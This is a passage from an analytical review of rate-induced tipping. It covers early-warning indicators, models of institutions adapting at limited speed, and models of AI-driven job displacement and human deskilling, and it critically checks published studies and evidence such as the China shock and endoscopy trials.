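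A system can therefore look undisturbed after its equilibrium has already become unstable. Stopping the driver at that point would not save it.

The time between the warning and the transition also fell as a power of the ramp speed, and Pavithran and Sujith conclude that at very high speeds it may be too short for any response. How early the warning came also depended on the indicator. Correlation between successive readings and the Hurst exponent, a measure of longer-lasting patterns in the fluctuations, both rose well before the tone began, while variance barely rose until the tone was starting.

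In rate-induced tipping, recovery can slow even though the equilibrium itself stays stable. In the sliding landscape with steady drift r, the recovery rate around the lagging state is 2√(μ − r). With μ = 1, it falls from 2 without drift to 0.63 at r = 0.9. If the drift speeds up slowly towards the critical rate, the usual warning signs should appear, since the speed then has an ordinary static threshold.

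A short burst of change is harder to detect. Take the S-shaped shift from 0 to 3 discussed earlier, whose critical rate parameter is 4/3. On the critical path x = −1 − λ/3, small disturbances shrink at the rate

2 − 4λ/3.

This rate starts at 2 and reaches zero at λ = 1.5, when the driver is moving fastest. After that, disturbances grow. The signal therefore exists, but the driver goes from 5 to 50 percent of its total shift in only 0.74 units of time. Estimating a variance to within about 20 percent takes a record of roughly 50 relaxation times, or 25 units here, so the transition would be over long before a single system produced enough data.

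Ritchie and Sieber avoided this problem by simulating many runs of the same system. Even then, variance and correlation rose only after the driver had passed its top speed. They traced the delay to the most likely tipping path, which crosses the threshold late.

The conventional warning signs can also appear when no tipping follows. In *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping*, Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026) simulated an oscillator under fast and slow change. Correlation and variance rose in both cases, but only the fast change caused tipping. Variance gave similar false alarms in a simple ocean model.

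### Newer methods

*Deep learning for predicting rate-induced tipping* (Huang, Bathiany, Ashwin and Boers, 2024) introduced a neural network that uses the earlier part of a system's path to estimate the probability that it will tip. The researchers tested it on three systems with a moving equilibrium and random disturbances. The tests included demanding cases in which some runs tip and others survive under exactly the same driver, so the driver alone can't be used to predict which will tip. The network distinguished these runs well before the transition, where conventional indicators generally fail. But the systems were simple, and a network trained on known equations may perform much worse on a system whose equations are unknown.

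In August 2026, Nathaniel and colleagues took a different approach, based on a Koopman model. This kind of model represents a complicated system by tracking many functions of its state, such as past readings or features learned by a neural network, and fitting a linear rule for how they change. The warning indicator is the error that remains when the model keeps only its most important components. For rate-induced tipping, they add the driver to the model's inputs. The error should grow if the equilibrium moves in a way the model cannot represent.

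Accuracy here is the chance that a randomly chosen tipping run scores higher than a randomly chosen run that doesn't tip. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In all three rate-induced tests, the indicator that included the driver outperformed variance and correlation.

These comparisons may overstate the method's ability to predict tipping, because the tipping runs had faster drivers than the others. In one test, the driver followed the S-curve above with a rate parameter of 1.25 in the tipping runs and 0.625 in the rest. Both are below the critical value of 4/3, so even the faster runs needed noise to tip. In the ocean test, the rate parameters were 0.017 and 0.005 respectively. A method that receives the driver as an input could separate the groups partly by the driver's speed, without detecting how close the system is to its basin boundary.

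Nathaniel and colleagues prove that a model's error can rise when the equilibrium moves in a way the model fails to represent. But an equilibrium can move in a system that merely lags and has no basin boundary to cross. They also give an example in which the system lags behind its equilibrium while the error stays at zero, because the model represents the dynamics exactly. A large error is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for tipping.

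A more realistic test used ten runs of a NASA climate model under a single emissions scenario. The Atlantic circulation weakened markedly in two runs and stayed relatively strong in eight. The indicator rose clearly around the year 2150 in the two runs that weakened and stayed fairly small in the others. Every run had the same emissions, so differences in the speed of emissions cannot explain this result. However, two tipping runs are a very small sample, and the test used the flow of sea ice through the Denmark Strait as the "driver". That flow is part of the climate system and differs between runs, and earlier research had already linked it to the weakening, so the choice of driver may explain some of the difference in the indicator.

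Nathaniel and colleagues also applied their method to historical records, including measurements from the 565 seconds before the 1996 blackout in western North America. Their indicator rose earlier than variance did. But records that lead up to known transitions cannot show how often a method gives false alarms.

When tipping is rare, most alarms can be false, even if the method is fairly accurate. Suppose a method detects 90 percent of systems that are about to tip and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. If one system in a hundred is about to tip, only about 8 percent of the alarms are correct. Setting an alarm level also requires examples of similar systems that did not tip. Nathaniel and colleagues concede that a rise in their indicator is hard to interpret without such a comparison, which is seldom available for real systems. Hastings and colleagues add that many warning methods need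 longer and better records than ecologists have.

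## Institutions and labour markets that adjust at a limited speed

The bacteria in the antibiotic experiment could survive a high dose if it was reached slowly enough for resistance to evolve. Schools, regulators and labour markets also take time to change their structure when conditions change. Two published models include an explicit limit on the speed of such adjustment. One, a general model of adaptive systems, has a critical rate. In the other, a model of AI and jobs, damage increases smoothly with the speed of adoption, without a critical rate.

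### Adapting to a moving environment

Vasconcelos, Marquitti and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-Induced Transitions in Networked Complex Adaptive Systems*, describe a system by its condition x and by ε, the environment that would suit it best. The driver is the actual environment, E. For a regulator, ε might be the technology that its rules fit, and E the technology that firms now use. The equations are

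dx/dt = −x² + 1 − (E − ε)²

dε/dt = α(E − ε),

where α is the adaptation rate. Call the difference E − ε the mismatch, m. With no mismatch, the first equation is the familiar fold turned upside down, with a stable state at +1 and a basin boundary at −1. A mismatch moves them to +√(1 − m²) and −√(1 − m²), and they merge at m = 1.

A system that could not adapt would therefore have a static threshold at a total change of 1. Adaptation removes this threshold because, if E stops at any new value, ε catches up with it and x returns to 1, unless x has already fallen too far.

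Now let E rise at a steady speed r. The mismatch follows

dm/dt = r − αm,

which is the equation for the lag in the linear model, so the mismatch settles at r/α. With α = 1 the results are:

| Speed r | Mismatch | Stable state | Basin boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.98 | −0.98 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.44 | −0.44 |
| 1.05 | 1.05 | none | none |

A system can survive a long change only if the rate of change r is below its adaptation rate α. The critical rate for unending change is therefore α, so a system that adapts twice as fast can follow a change twice as fast.

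Even below the limit, a higher speed makes shocks more likely to cause tipping. At r = 0.6, the condition settles at 0.8 instead of 1, and the barrier against shocks falls from 1.33 to 0.68. By Kramers' formula with a noise intensity of 0.1, escapes become more than 500 times as frequent.

When r is just above the limit, the system collapses slowly. At r = 1.05, the stable state vanishes after about 3 units of time, but x takes about 7.4 more to fall past −1. If the environment stopped changing during that time, the system would recover as long as x was above about −0.7.

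The total size of the change matters too. If E changes by less than 1 in total, the mismatch never reaches 1, so a system that starts at equilibrium is safe at any speed. Vasconcelos and colleagues use this as the limit of the safe region, but it is stricter than necessary because the system begins to adapt at once, while x takes time to fall. For an instant jump with α = 1, the equations can be solved exactly, and the system tips only if the jump exceeds about 2.4. The limit is about 1.9 for α = 0.5 and about 3.1 for α = 2. Beyond the limit, the old state lies outside the new basin, so this is another case of basin instability.

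### Slow adaptation is not enough for tipping

The critical rate in this model comes from the assumption that the system falls apart when the mismatch exceeds 1. To see this, keep the adaptation equation and replace the first equation with

dx/dt = 1 − m² − x.

The mismatch still settles at r/α, and the condition settles at 1 − (r/α)². With α = 1, the condition settles at 0.64 when r = 0.6 and at −0.10 when r = 1.05. It declines smoothly through r = α, and x returns to 1 whenever the environment stops changing. The rate effect is therefore graded, even though the system adapts just as slowly as before.

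So to show that an institution could tip, one has to show both that it adapts more slowly than its environment changes and that there is a mismatch beyond which it cannot hold together. Some institutions may well have such a point. For example, a regulator that falls far enough behind might lose its experts, and with them its ability to catch up. But this needs evidence in each case, which the model does not provide, since Vasconcelos and colleagues chose their equation because it is a simple standard form that includes such a point.

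### Systems that help each other adapt

In a second version of the model, each system's adaptation rate depends on the condition of its neighbours in a network. A neighbour in good condition contributes fully to that rate, and one that has tipped contributes nothing.

This lowers the critical rate. Suppose all systems have equally many neighbours and the same condition x, and that α would be 1 if x were 1. The adaptation rate is then (1 + x)/2. When x falls, adaptation slows, which increases the mismatch and lowers x further. A steady state requires

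r = ½(1 + x)·√(1 − x²),

and the right side never exceeds about 0.65. A change at a speed of 0.7 would therefore tip the whole group, although a single system with a fixed adaptation rate of 1 would survive it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues simulated 30 networks of 1,000 systems, each with a few well-connected hubs and many poorly connected members. Only some networks collapsed at speeds in a narrow range near 0.475, and all of them collapsed at higher speeds. Poorly connected systems tipped first because they had fewer neighbours to help them adapt. The hubs lasted longer but eventually tipped too, because much of their support came from these poorly connected neighbours.

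This order depends on the assumption that connections only help. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that connections can also spread shocks, in which case well-connected systems might tip sooner.

They also suggest that AI could cause a rate-induced transition. In their view, AI is developing many orders of magnitude faster than governance and regulatory institutions can adapt, and the resulting harms could far exceed the benefits. They don't test this, estimate r or α for any institution, or give evidence of a point at which one would collapse. In the model, r/α is meaningful because the largest tolerable mismatch is set to 1. To interpret the ratio for a real regulator, one would first have to measure the largest mismatch it can tolerate.

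### A queue for retraining

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, applies the idea of limited adjustment to jobs. AI eventually takes over a fixed share ī of all jobs, and only the speed of adoption varies. If a is the fraction of this automation that is complete, then

da/dt = κ·a(1 − a).

This is logistic growth, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up, and slows again as it nears completion. The parameter κ sets the speed. Workers lose their jobs at a rate of ī·κ·a(1 − a), which peaks at īκ/4 when adoption is half complete.

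Take two economies in which AI eventually replaces 30 percent of jobs:

| Adoption speed κ (per year) | Time from 10% to 90% of adoption | Peak job loss (share of all workers per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11 years | 3% |
| 0.8 | 5.5 years | 6% |

Both end with the same level of automation. The faster one just has to cope with the job losses in half the time.

In the model, workers who lose routine jobs become unemployed and start retraining. They complete it at a rate ρ and move into non-routine work, or give up at a rate h and leave the labour force for good. The number of unemployed people, U, therefore changes according to

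dU/dt = new job losses − (ρ + h)·U.

If ρ is 0.4 a year and nobody gives up, unemployment peaks at about 6.5 percent of the workforce when κ = 0.4 and 10.7 percent when κ = 0.8. Doubling the speed of adoption less than doubles peak unemployment, because some people finish retraining while others are still losing their jobs.

The rate at which people give up on retraining depends on congestion and wages. Congestion is the number of new job losses divided by the number of people who complete retraining in the same period. When it rises, staying in the queue becomes less worthwhile. Wages for non-routine work fall as more retrained people compete for a fixed set of tasks, and lower wages make retraining less attractive.

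Levy Yeyati derives four propositions:

- Peak unemployment rises with the speed of adoption and with the share of jobs automated. It falls if retraining is faster.
- Faster adoption causes more people to leave the labour force permanently, and faster retraining reduces this number.
- During the transition, faster adoption pushes non-routine wages lower. In the long run, these wages end up higher than under slow adoption, because fewer people complete retraining and compete for the work. (The paper's abstract gives the opposite order for wages, but the proposition and the calibration agree on this one.)
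- Social welfare is highest at an intermediate speed, below the one firms would choose, provided that permanent exit is costly enough to society.

A calibration illustrates the size of the effects. It assumes that AI eventually replaces 35 percent of jobs and that ρ is 0.2 a year:

| Adoption speed κ | Share of the workforce that leaves permanently |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3% |
| 0.15 | 6.8% |
| 0.36 | 10.7% |
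| 1.00 | 14.7% |
| 1.20 | 15% |

These figures depend on assumed values for how strongly people respond to congestion and wages, so they are not forecasts. The paper's main comparison, between κ = 0.15 and κ = 1.00, also uses speeds outside the 0.3 to 0.6 range that Levy Yeyati gives as the calibration target.

In that comparison, non-routine wages are lower under fast adoption for about 33 years and higher afterwards, ending at 85 percent of their original level, compared with 80 percent under slow adoption. Cumulative earnings from non-routine work over a century differ by only 0.7 percent, so most of the harm in the model comes from the assumed social cost of people leaving the labour force.

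### Permanent damage without tipping

The lasting outcome in Levy Yeyati's model depends on speed, but the model has no critical rate, so this is not rate-induced tipping. Permanent exit rises steadily with κ and then flattens out, and no small increase in speed suddenly changes the outcome.

The exit is permanent because the model assumes that nobody who leaves the labour force returns, whether the transition is slow or fast. Once adoption is over, any number of people outside the labour force can be a final state, so there are no separate basins and no boundary for the economy to cross. In this model, the damage is permanent but varies gradually with the speed of adoption.

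The calibrated equations show why the curve flattens. Write q for congestion and w for the non-routine wage relative to its starting level. People give up at the rate

h = 0.02 + 0.12q − 0.15w,

or at zero if this is negative. Since q is new job losses divided by 0.2U, the number of people who give up per year is

h·U = 0.6 × new job losses − (0.15w − 0.02)·U.

As long as w stays above about 0.13, the last term only reduces the total, so permanent exit cannot exceed 60 percent of the workers who lose their jobs, or 21 percent of the workforce, however fast adoption is.

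Tipping would require a feedback strong enough to create a second stable state. In Levy Yeyati's model, when fewer people retrain, fewer compete for non-routine work, so the wage equation implies that wages are higher and giving up is less attractive. This feedback dampens the effect of speed on exit. It contradicts Levy Yeyati's description of a self-reinforcing loop in which exits slow retraining and this depresses wages further.

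### What fixed retraining capacity means

The result also depends on how the model treats retraining. Levy Yeyati describes retraining as a pipeline with finite capacity, but ρ is a rate per person, so if twice as many people are waiting, twice as many finish each year. Faster adoption leads to more exits only because people respond to congestion and wages. If nobody gave up, each unemployed worker would spend the same average time retraining at any speed of adoption.

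A stricter limit would be a fixed number of retraining places, say enough for 3 percent of the workforce a year, however many people are waiting. In the example with ī = 0.3, adoption at κ = 0.4 never pushes job losses above 3 percent a year, so no backlog forms. At κ = 0.8, job losses exceed the limit for about 4.4 years, and the backlog reaches 8 percent of the workforce. Someone who joins the queue at its longest waits about 2.7 years.

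This version has a threshold speed, κ = 0.4, above which a backlog appears, but it still doesn't tip. A speed slightly above 0.4 produces only a short backlog, and every backlog eventually clears because job losses slow as adoption nears completion. The model would tip only if a long backlog reduced the capacity to clear it. That could happen if people lost basic skills while they waited, or if lower tax revenue forced training centres to close.

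Capacity could also grow if governments expand training when unemployment rises, or if firms retrain workers before dismissing them. Levy Yeyati points out that retraining within firms would keep people out of the public queue. The baseline model leaves out both responses, so it probably overstates the effect of speed where they are strong.

### New tasks and the race with capital

The baseline model also assumes that AI creates no new kinds of work, so all retrained workers have to move into existing non-routine tasks, which is why their wages fall. The model leaves out most of the demand that higher productivity could create. Levy Yeyati acknowledges that this omission overstates both the fall in wages and the number of people who leave.

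An extension adds new tasks, which appear at their own speed. Faster task creation raises wages and reduces permanent exit, but the total number of new tasks also matters. In the calibration with κ = 1.00, non-routine employment grows from 65 to 83.5 percent of the workforce. To keep wages at their original level, new tasks would have to absorb at least the additional 18.5 percent. If they absorbed only 5 percent, wages would fall even if all the new tasks appeared immediately.

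Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study a different race, between automation and the accumulation of capital such as machines and computing power. In their model everyone stays employed, so automation that is too fast lowers wages instead of causing unemployment.

Automation has two opposing effects on wages. It makes the economy more productive, which raises them, and it concentrates workers on fewer tasks, which lowers them. Additional capital raises wages because it makes labour relatively scarce. If K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, labour stays scarce as long as the automated share of tasks is below

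(K/L)/(1 + K/L).

Above this limit, firms use workers and machines interchangeably for some tasks, and a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital.

Suppose K/L is 3, so the limit is 75 percent. For automation to reach 80 percent without crossing the limit, K/L has to rise to 4, which takes about six years at a growth rate of 5 percent a year. If automation rises from 70 to 80 percent within two years, it crosses the limit, and labour loses its scarcity until K/L reaches 4 about four years later. If the rise takes six years, automation never crosses the limit.

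One of Korinek and Suh's scenarios follows this pattern. A burst of automation makes wages collapse, and they recover once enough capital has accumulated. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) concludes more generally that wages may fall if automation proceeds too quickly, even if some tasks are never automated.

This isn't tipping either, because the model has only one equilibrium wage for a given amount of capital and level of automation, so wages don't get stuck at the lower level. They can still fall steeply. In an example with ten times as much capital as labour, wages drop by about 85 percent once automation passes roughly 83 percent of tasks.

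In Korinek and Suh's model, the speed of automation matters if some work can never be automated. It matters much less if AI can eventually do every task, because wages then collapse when full automation arrives, whether that takes five years or twenty. This resembles a static threshold, since slower progress only delays the collapse.

### Do displaced workers come back?

The most important assumption in Levy Yeyati's model is that nobody returns to work. Suppose instead that people who have left the labour force return to the queue at 10 percent a year. In the calibration, nobody gives up once the job losses have stopped, so everyone who returns eventually retrains. The number of people outside the labour force would then halve about every seven years. The 8-percentage-point gap between slow and fast adoption would shrink to about 1 point after two decades, and in the long run the speed of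 adoption would have no effect on participation.

The best evidence on this question comes from the "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports that displaced many American manufacturing workers after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The surge levelled off around 2010, so researchers can see how labour markets fared afterwards.

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, found that local labour markets more exposed to import competition from China still had lower employment rates and incomes in 2019. Import competition reduced the share of the population working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points. They found that 86 percent of this loss appeared as a lower overall employment rate, so other industries made up for very little of it. They also report that average real incomes seem to have fallen in many places, even after a generous allowance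 for the benefit of cheaper goods.

This looks like support for permanent exit, but a region's employment rate cannot show what happened to the workers who lost their jobs. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, therefore followed individuals from 2000 to 2019. For regions, they estimate the following effects of one standard deviation of additional exposure to Chinese imports:

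| | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate | −1.4 | −1.0 |

The figures for jobs are percentages of the working-age population in 2000, and the last row is in percentage points. Exposed regions more than regained the jobs they had lost, but their working-age populations also grew, so the employment rate stayed lower. The 2019 estimate for that rate has a standard error of about 0.6, so it doesn't rule out a full recovery.

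Most of the new jobs went to young people entering the labour market and to immigrants. The jobs were mainly in services such as health care, education and retail, and many were in industries that pay relatively low wages.

By contrast, the employment rate of the original manufacturing workers fell by nearly 1 percentage point by 2010 for each standard deviation of exposure, but by 2019 it had mostly caught up with that of similar workers elsewhere. Many had moved to other industries in the same region. Autor and colleagues conclude that these workers' earnings did not fully recover, though most stayed in the labour market.

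That is evidence against a strict no-return assumption. Still, recovery took more than a decade and was uneven. Workers who started in low-paying manufacturing industries had regained only about half of their lost employment by 2019. The study also drops people from the sample when they turn 65, so some of the apparent recovery may come from older workers who gave up looking for work and later passed that age.

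Permanent exit is a more plausible assumption for older workers, because many have too few working years left to benefit from a slow recovery. A follow-up by Levy Yeyati, *Too Old to Adjust* (2026), adds age to the model. In this version, older workers give up more readily and complete retraining less often, so an ageing workforce suffers more from rapid adoption even if training institutions stay the same.

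The China shock provides much less evidence on whether speed itself did the damage. Autor and colleagues compare regions that faced different amounts of import competition over the same period, from 2000 to 2007. A region with a larger shock therefore also had a faster one, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of speed. The method also estimates a single average effect per unit of exposure, which would not reveal a critical rate if one existed. Because it compares regions with each other, it also misses any effect that all of them shared.

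The evidence shows that labour markets can have long relaxation times. In the linear tracking model, a labour market with a relaxation time of ten years would stay about ten years behind a steadily moving equilibrium.

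## AI use and the loss of human skill

In Levy Yeyati's model, the queue for retraining always clears, because a long wait does not damage the capacity to retrain. In two models from 2026, by contrast, the less skill people have, the harder it is to rebuild. This feedback creates a second stable state, in which the skill is gone, and a basin boundary between the two states. Both models can tip, but whether the speed of AI adoption can make them tip depends largely on where people start.

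### Skill that depends on exploration

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models people's ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, written z and running from 0 to 1. People maintain this ability by exploring, which means diagnosing problems, testing alternatives and correcting mistakes themselves. AI use, a, also runs from 0 to 1 and changes the amount of exploration, s:

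s = s₀ − αa

dz/dt = ηsz^γ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z.

Here α is the amount of exploration that full AI use displaces. In the second equation, the first term is the growth of skill through exploration and the second term is its decay. Battu assumes that γ is greater than 1, because rebuilding a weak skill takes mentors, routines and prior knowledge that disappear along with it. With γ = 2, halving a low level of skill roughly quarters its growth but only halves its decay, so below some level skill decays faster than it grows.

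Battu illustrates the model with η = 4, ρ = 1, γ = 2, s₀ = 0.85 and α = 0.6, and says that these values are not calibrated. They give the following equilibria:

| AI use a | Exploration s | Skilled state | Basin boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.954 | 0.046 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.856 | 0.144 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.713 | 0.287 |
| 0.583 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| above 0.583 | below 0.50 | none | none |

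The skilled state and the boundary merge at a static threshold, a ≈ 0.583. If AI use stays above it, skill declines to zero from any starting level.

### Why speed cannot tip a skilled population

Suppose a skilled population starts without AI and then increases its use to some level below 0.583. Skill starts at 0.954 and falls towards the new skilled state, which is above 0.5. The basin boundary never rises above 0.5, so people stay in the skilled state's basin even if AI use jumps instantly. The lag in skill helps, because people who have just adopted AI are still more skilled than they can remain at the new level of use.

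This does not depend on the particular numbers. Battu proves that, when α is positive, more AI use slows the growth of skill at every skill level. As AI use increases, the skilled state therefore falls and the boundary rises until they meet at a level between their starting points, as in the fold without a tilt described earlier. The old skilled state always lies above the new boundary, so there is no basin instability.

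Once AI use passes the threshold, what counts is how far it goes and how long it lasts. If people later stop using AI, the skilled state exists again, and they return to it unless their skill has fallen below 0.046. The times below are calculations from the published equation and do not appear in Battu's paper:

| Level of AI use | Time until skill no longer recovers after AI use ends |
|---|---|
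| 0.6 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 11.5 |
| 0.8 | 7.9 |
| 1 | 5.1 |

One unit of time is how long a completely unused skill takes to fall to 37 percent of its starting level. If people cut their AI use to 0.3 instead of stopping, the boundary is 0.144, and they can no longer recover the skill after only 3.4 units of full AI use.

A temporary rise in AI use is more dangerous when it is slow, because use stays above the threshold for longer. In Battu's simulation of a slow rise to full use and back, skill does not recover after AI use returns to zero. A quick rise and fall would be a safe overshoot, in which use crosses the threshold but skill recovers.

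### People who are still learning

The argument above applies to people who are already skilled. Learners start below the skilled state, and speed can matter for them even below the threshold.

Take a group at z = 0.2. Without AI they would eventually reach 0.954. Now let AI use rise steadily from 0 to 0.5, where the boundary is 0.287. Solving Battu's equation numerically gives these results:

- If the rise takes 1 unit of time, their skill is only about 0.24 when it ends, and it then dwindles to zero.
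- If the rise takes 2 units, their skill gets to about 0.33 and goes on to the skilled state at 0.713.

The driver ends at the same value in both cases, so this is a true rate effect. As in Yoshioka's population model, only those still growing are at risk, so the effect counts as rate-induced tipping under definitions that allow any starting state. Battu also suggests that the same AI output may help an expert explore while replacing the exploration a novice needs, which would make learners worse off.

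### Noise that people need

Battu's model contains noise too, but it represents exploration, and too little of it is the problem. A second equation describes the routine that a worker or firm currently follows as a position in a landscape of hollows. Random experimentation occasionally carries them over a crest to a different routine. The noise intensity is Dz, so by Kramers' formula the escape rate is roughly proportional to

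e^(−ΔV/(Dz)).

If the barrier is five times D, a fall in skill from 0.954 to 0.713 makes escape about six times rarer. Nobody would notice the loss until circumstances changed and the current routine stopped working well, so Battu argues for testing people on new kinds of problems instead of measuring their output on familiar ones.

### Delegation that feeds on itself

In Battu's model, somebody outside the equations decides how much AI people use. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, let delegation respond to skill. Write H for human skill, K for the capability of AI, and u for the share of tasks that people delegate. With the parameter values that they use as a baseline, their equations are

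dH/dt = 0.05(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − u) − 0.03Hu

du/dt = 0.5u(1 − u)(K − H + u).

People learn from the tasks they still do and forget in proportion to what they delegate. Delegation grows if AI is better than they are. People also delegate more when others do, and the final u represents this social pressure.

For K below 1 there are two stable states. People either have full skill and delegate nothing (H = 1, u = 0), or have no skill and delegate everything. As K rises, the basin boundary moves closer to the full-skill state, which stays fixed and loses stability when K reaches 1. The unstable equilibrium on the boundary lies at about 27 percent delegation when K is 0.5, 9 percent when K is 0.85 and 3 percent when K is 0.95, so the same small amount of delegation becomes riskier as AI improves.

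Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people for 200 steps, with random variation in each person's skill and delegation. They ran this 50 times at each of 50 values of K, and AI was unavailable in 5 percent of steps. Average skill over the last 20 steps was:

| AI capability K | Average skill |
|---|---|
| below 0.80 | above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

Skill collapses long before K reaches the static threshold of 1. Park and colleagues attribute this to chance pushing individuals across the boundary while the skilled state is still stable, which would make it noise-induced tipping.

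The mechanism is plausible because the boundary is so close, but their results do not establish it. The simulated people start with a skill of about 0.8 and already delegate about 10 percent of their tasks. From there, the two equations above lead to collapse at K = 0.85 without any noise. This calculation leaves out the outages and the "scope" of AI, a setting in the simulation that does not appear in the published equations. If people start at a skill of 0.95 and delegate 2 percent, delegation dies out at the same K. The paper's supplement also reports a threshold near 0.85 both with and without noise. The 0.85 threshold may therefore depend more on the chosen starting point than on noise, and a different start would give a different figure.

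### When the speed of AI progress matters in this model

If nobody delegates anything, how fast K rises makes no difference below K = 1. The right-hand side of the second equation has a factor of u, so delegation that starts at exactly zero stays at zero.

When some work is already delegated, the speed at which K rises can determine whether skill survives. Suppose skill again starts at 0.8 and delegation at 10 percent, and K rises steadily from 0.6 to 0.85. In the noise-free equations, skill collapses if the rise takes 5 units of time and survives if it takes 50. While K is low, people outperform AI, so delegation shrinks and skill grows. A slow rise gives this enough time to happen before the boundary gets too close, much as the sound in the heated duct had time to fade when the power rose slowly.

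This is not evidence that slower AI progress protects skill in practice. Slower progress helps in the model only because people gradually stop using AI altogether while it is worse than they are. Real people often delegate to tools less capable than they are because the tools are cheaper or quicker. If delegation does not fade while AI is weak, a slower rise in K does not protect skill.

### How permanent is the loss?

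Park and colleagues call the dependent state nearly irreversible and write that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Their equations do not support this. In them, skill takes about 92 units of time to rise from 0 to 0.5 after AI is removed completely. The supplement gives about 2,000 units for this, while the main paper gives a recovery time of 77.8. Relearning is slow at first, but a population that delegates everything takes about 146 units to fall from 0.8 to 0.01 and only about 105 to climb back once AI is gone.

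In the model, people's skill stays low because they keep delegating to AI. Someone with almost no skill performs worse than even a mediocre AI, so they go on delegating after K returns to an earlier, safer level, and their skill does not recover. This is hysteresis, but a long period without AI would end it.

Outages help for the same reason. At K = 0.9, average skill ends at 0.127 if AI never fails and at 0.346 if it is unavailable a quarter of the time. Requiring people to do 20 percent of tasks without AI raises skill from 0.159 to 0.305. Park and colleagues correctly describe this as preserving 92 percent more capability, but the simulated population still loses more than half of its initial skill.

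### What the deskilling studies measure

Park and colleagues connect their model to four fields. They take one observed loss from each and convert it into a rate of forgetting:

| Group | Loss, as Park and colleagues report it | Rate of forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| School students | 17% lower exam scores after four sessions with GPT-4 | 0.047 per session |
| Endoscopists | 21% lower detection after 12 weeks with AI | 0.02 per week |
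| GPS users | About 30% worse spatial memory over 3 years | 0.01 per month |
| Airline pilots | 38% failed basic awareness tasks after long use of autopilots | 0.002 per month |

The conversion divides −ln(1 − loss) by the time. It gives a rate for any loss, so it doesn't test the model. Two of the losses are also approximate. The figure for GPS users comes from a correlation, and the one for pilots treats a 38 percent failure rate as a 38 percent loss of skill. None of the four conversions estimates how fast people relearn or whether skill can fall so low that they can't. Park and colleagues accept this, and say that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

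The endoscopy result is the most worrying of the four because it involves experienced doctors whose work affects patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that after AI came into routine use, these doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4 percent before. But the study only compared the periods before and after, so other changes could explain the fall, and Sánchez treats it as a signal to investigate.

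A later trial did not find a similar fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before the AI period and 27.2 percent after it. The less experienced doctors found more while they had AI, and showed no significant gain or loss afterwards. The fall in the earlier study corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just below the 95 percent interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors (0.76 to 1.12). The studies counted different growths and both had few doctors, so deskilling in endoscopy remains possible but is far from established.

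### Test scores and the counting of parameters

The broadest evidence in Park and colleagues' paper comes from mathematics scores in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. They used the spread of internet access in each country as a stand-in for delegation, and nearly all of the data predate generative AI. Their skill equation explains 94.6 percent of the variation in scores with three parameters, while an exponential decline explains 96.1 percent with 16 parameters.

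They compared the two using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes extra parameters and is better when lower. Their model scored 521 and the exponential 547. However, a differential equation also needs a starting score for each country, and the three parameters do not include any. If those starting scores come from the data, a fair count would add 15 parameters and about 69 points, raising the model's BIC to roughly 590, clearly worse than the exponential's.

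Even a perfect fit would provide little evidence about tipping. The fit takes delegation as given, so it doesn't test the equation for delegation or the boundary that the two equations create together. Many ordinary explanations, including the pandemic and changes in curricula, would also predict a gradual decline.

Newer results leave the matter open. According to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, average mathematics scores in its member countries fell another 9 points to 463, and reading fell by about 14, while science did not change. If technology were eroding skill in general, science scores would probably have fallen over those three years too. The OECD (2026) also reports that students who did not use AI to draft their written assignments outperformed those who did, but this may be because weaker students are more likely to use AI for drafting.

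### Reading AI capability off a benchmark

Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing an AI model's test score by that of human experts, capping the result at 1, and averaging over four tests covering general knowledge, coding, medicine and law. K is 0.57 for GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1, from April 2025. By this estimate, AI crossed the danger level in 2023.

GPT-4.1 already had the maximum score on two of the four tests, and stronger models have appeared since, so K measured this way is now at or near 1 and cannot register further progress. But a perfect score on an exam with fixed answers does not mean that AI matches experts across a whole job, and Park and colleagues call their estimates upper bounds, so the true K may be lower. If K really were 1, the skilled state would lose stability in the equations, and anyone who delegates at all would be on the way to losing their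 skill, however slowly AI improves from here.

Calculators raise a similar problem. Their K for arithmetic is close to 1, yet *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' skills. Park and colleagues answer that calculators are safe because their scope is narrow. That may be right, but then K alone is not enough to distinguish safe technologies from dangerous ones.

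*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, provides some direct evidence on whether better models do more harm. It found no significant difference in learning between studies that used GPT-3.5 and those that used GPT-4, although the two models lie on opposite sides of the supposed threshold. This is only weak evidence against a threshold, because the tasks rarely needed GPT-4's extra ability.

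### AI that supports learning

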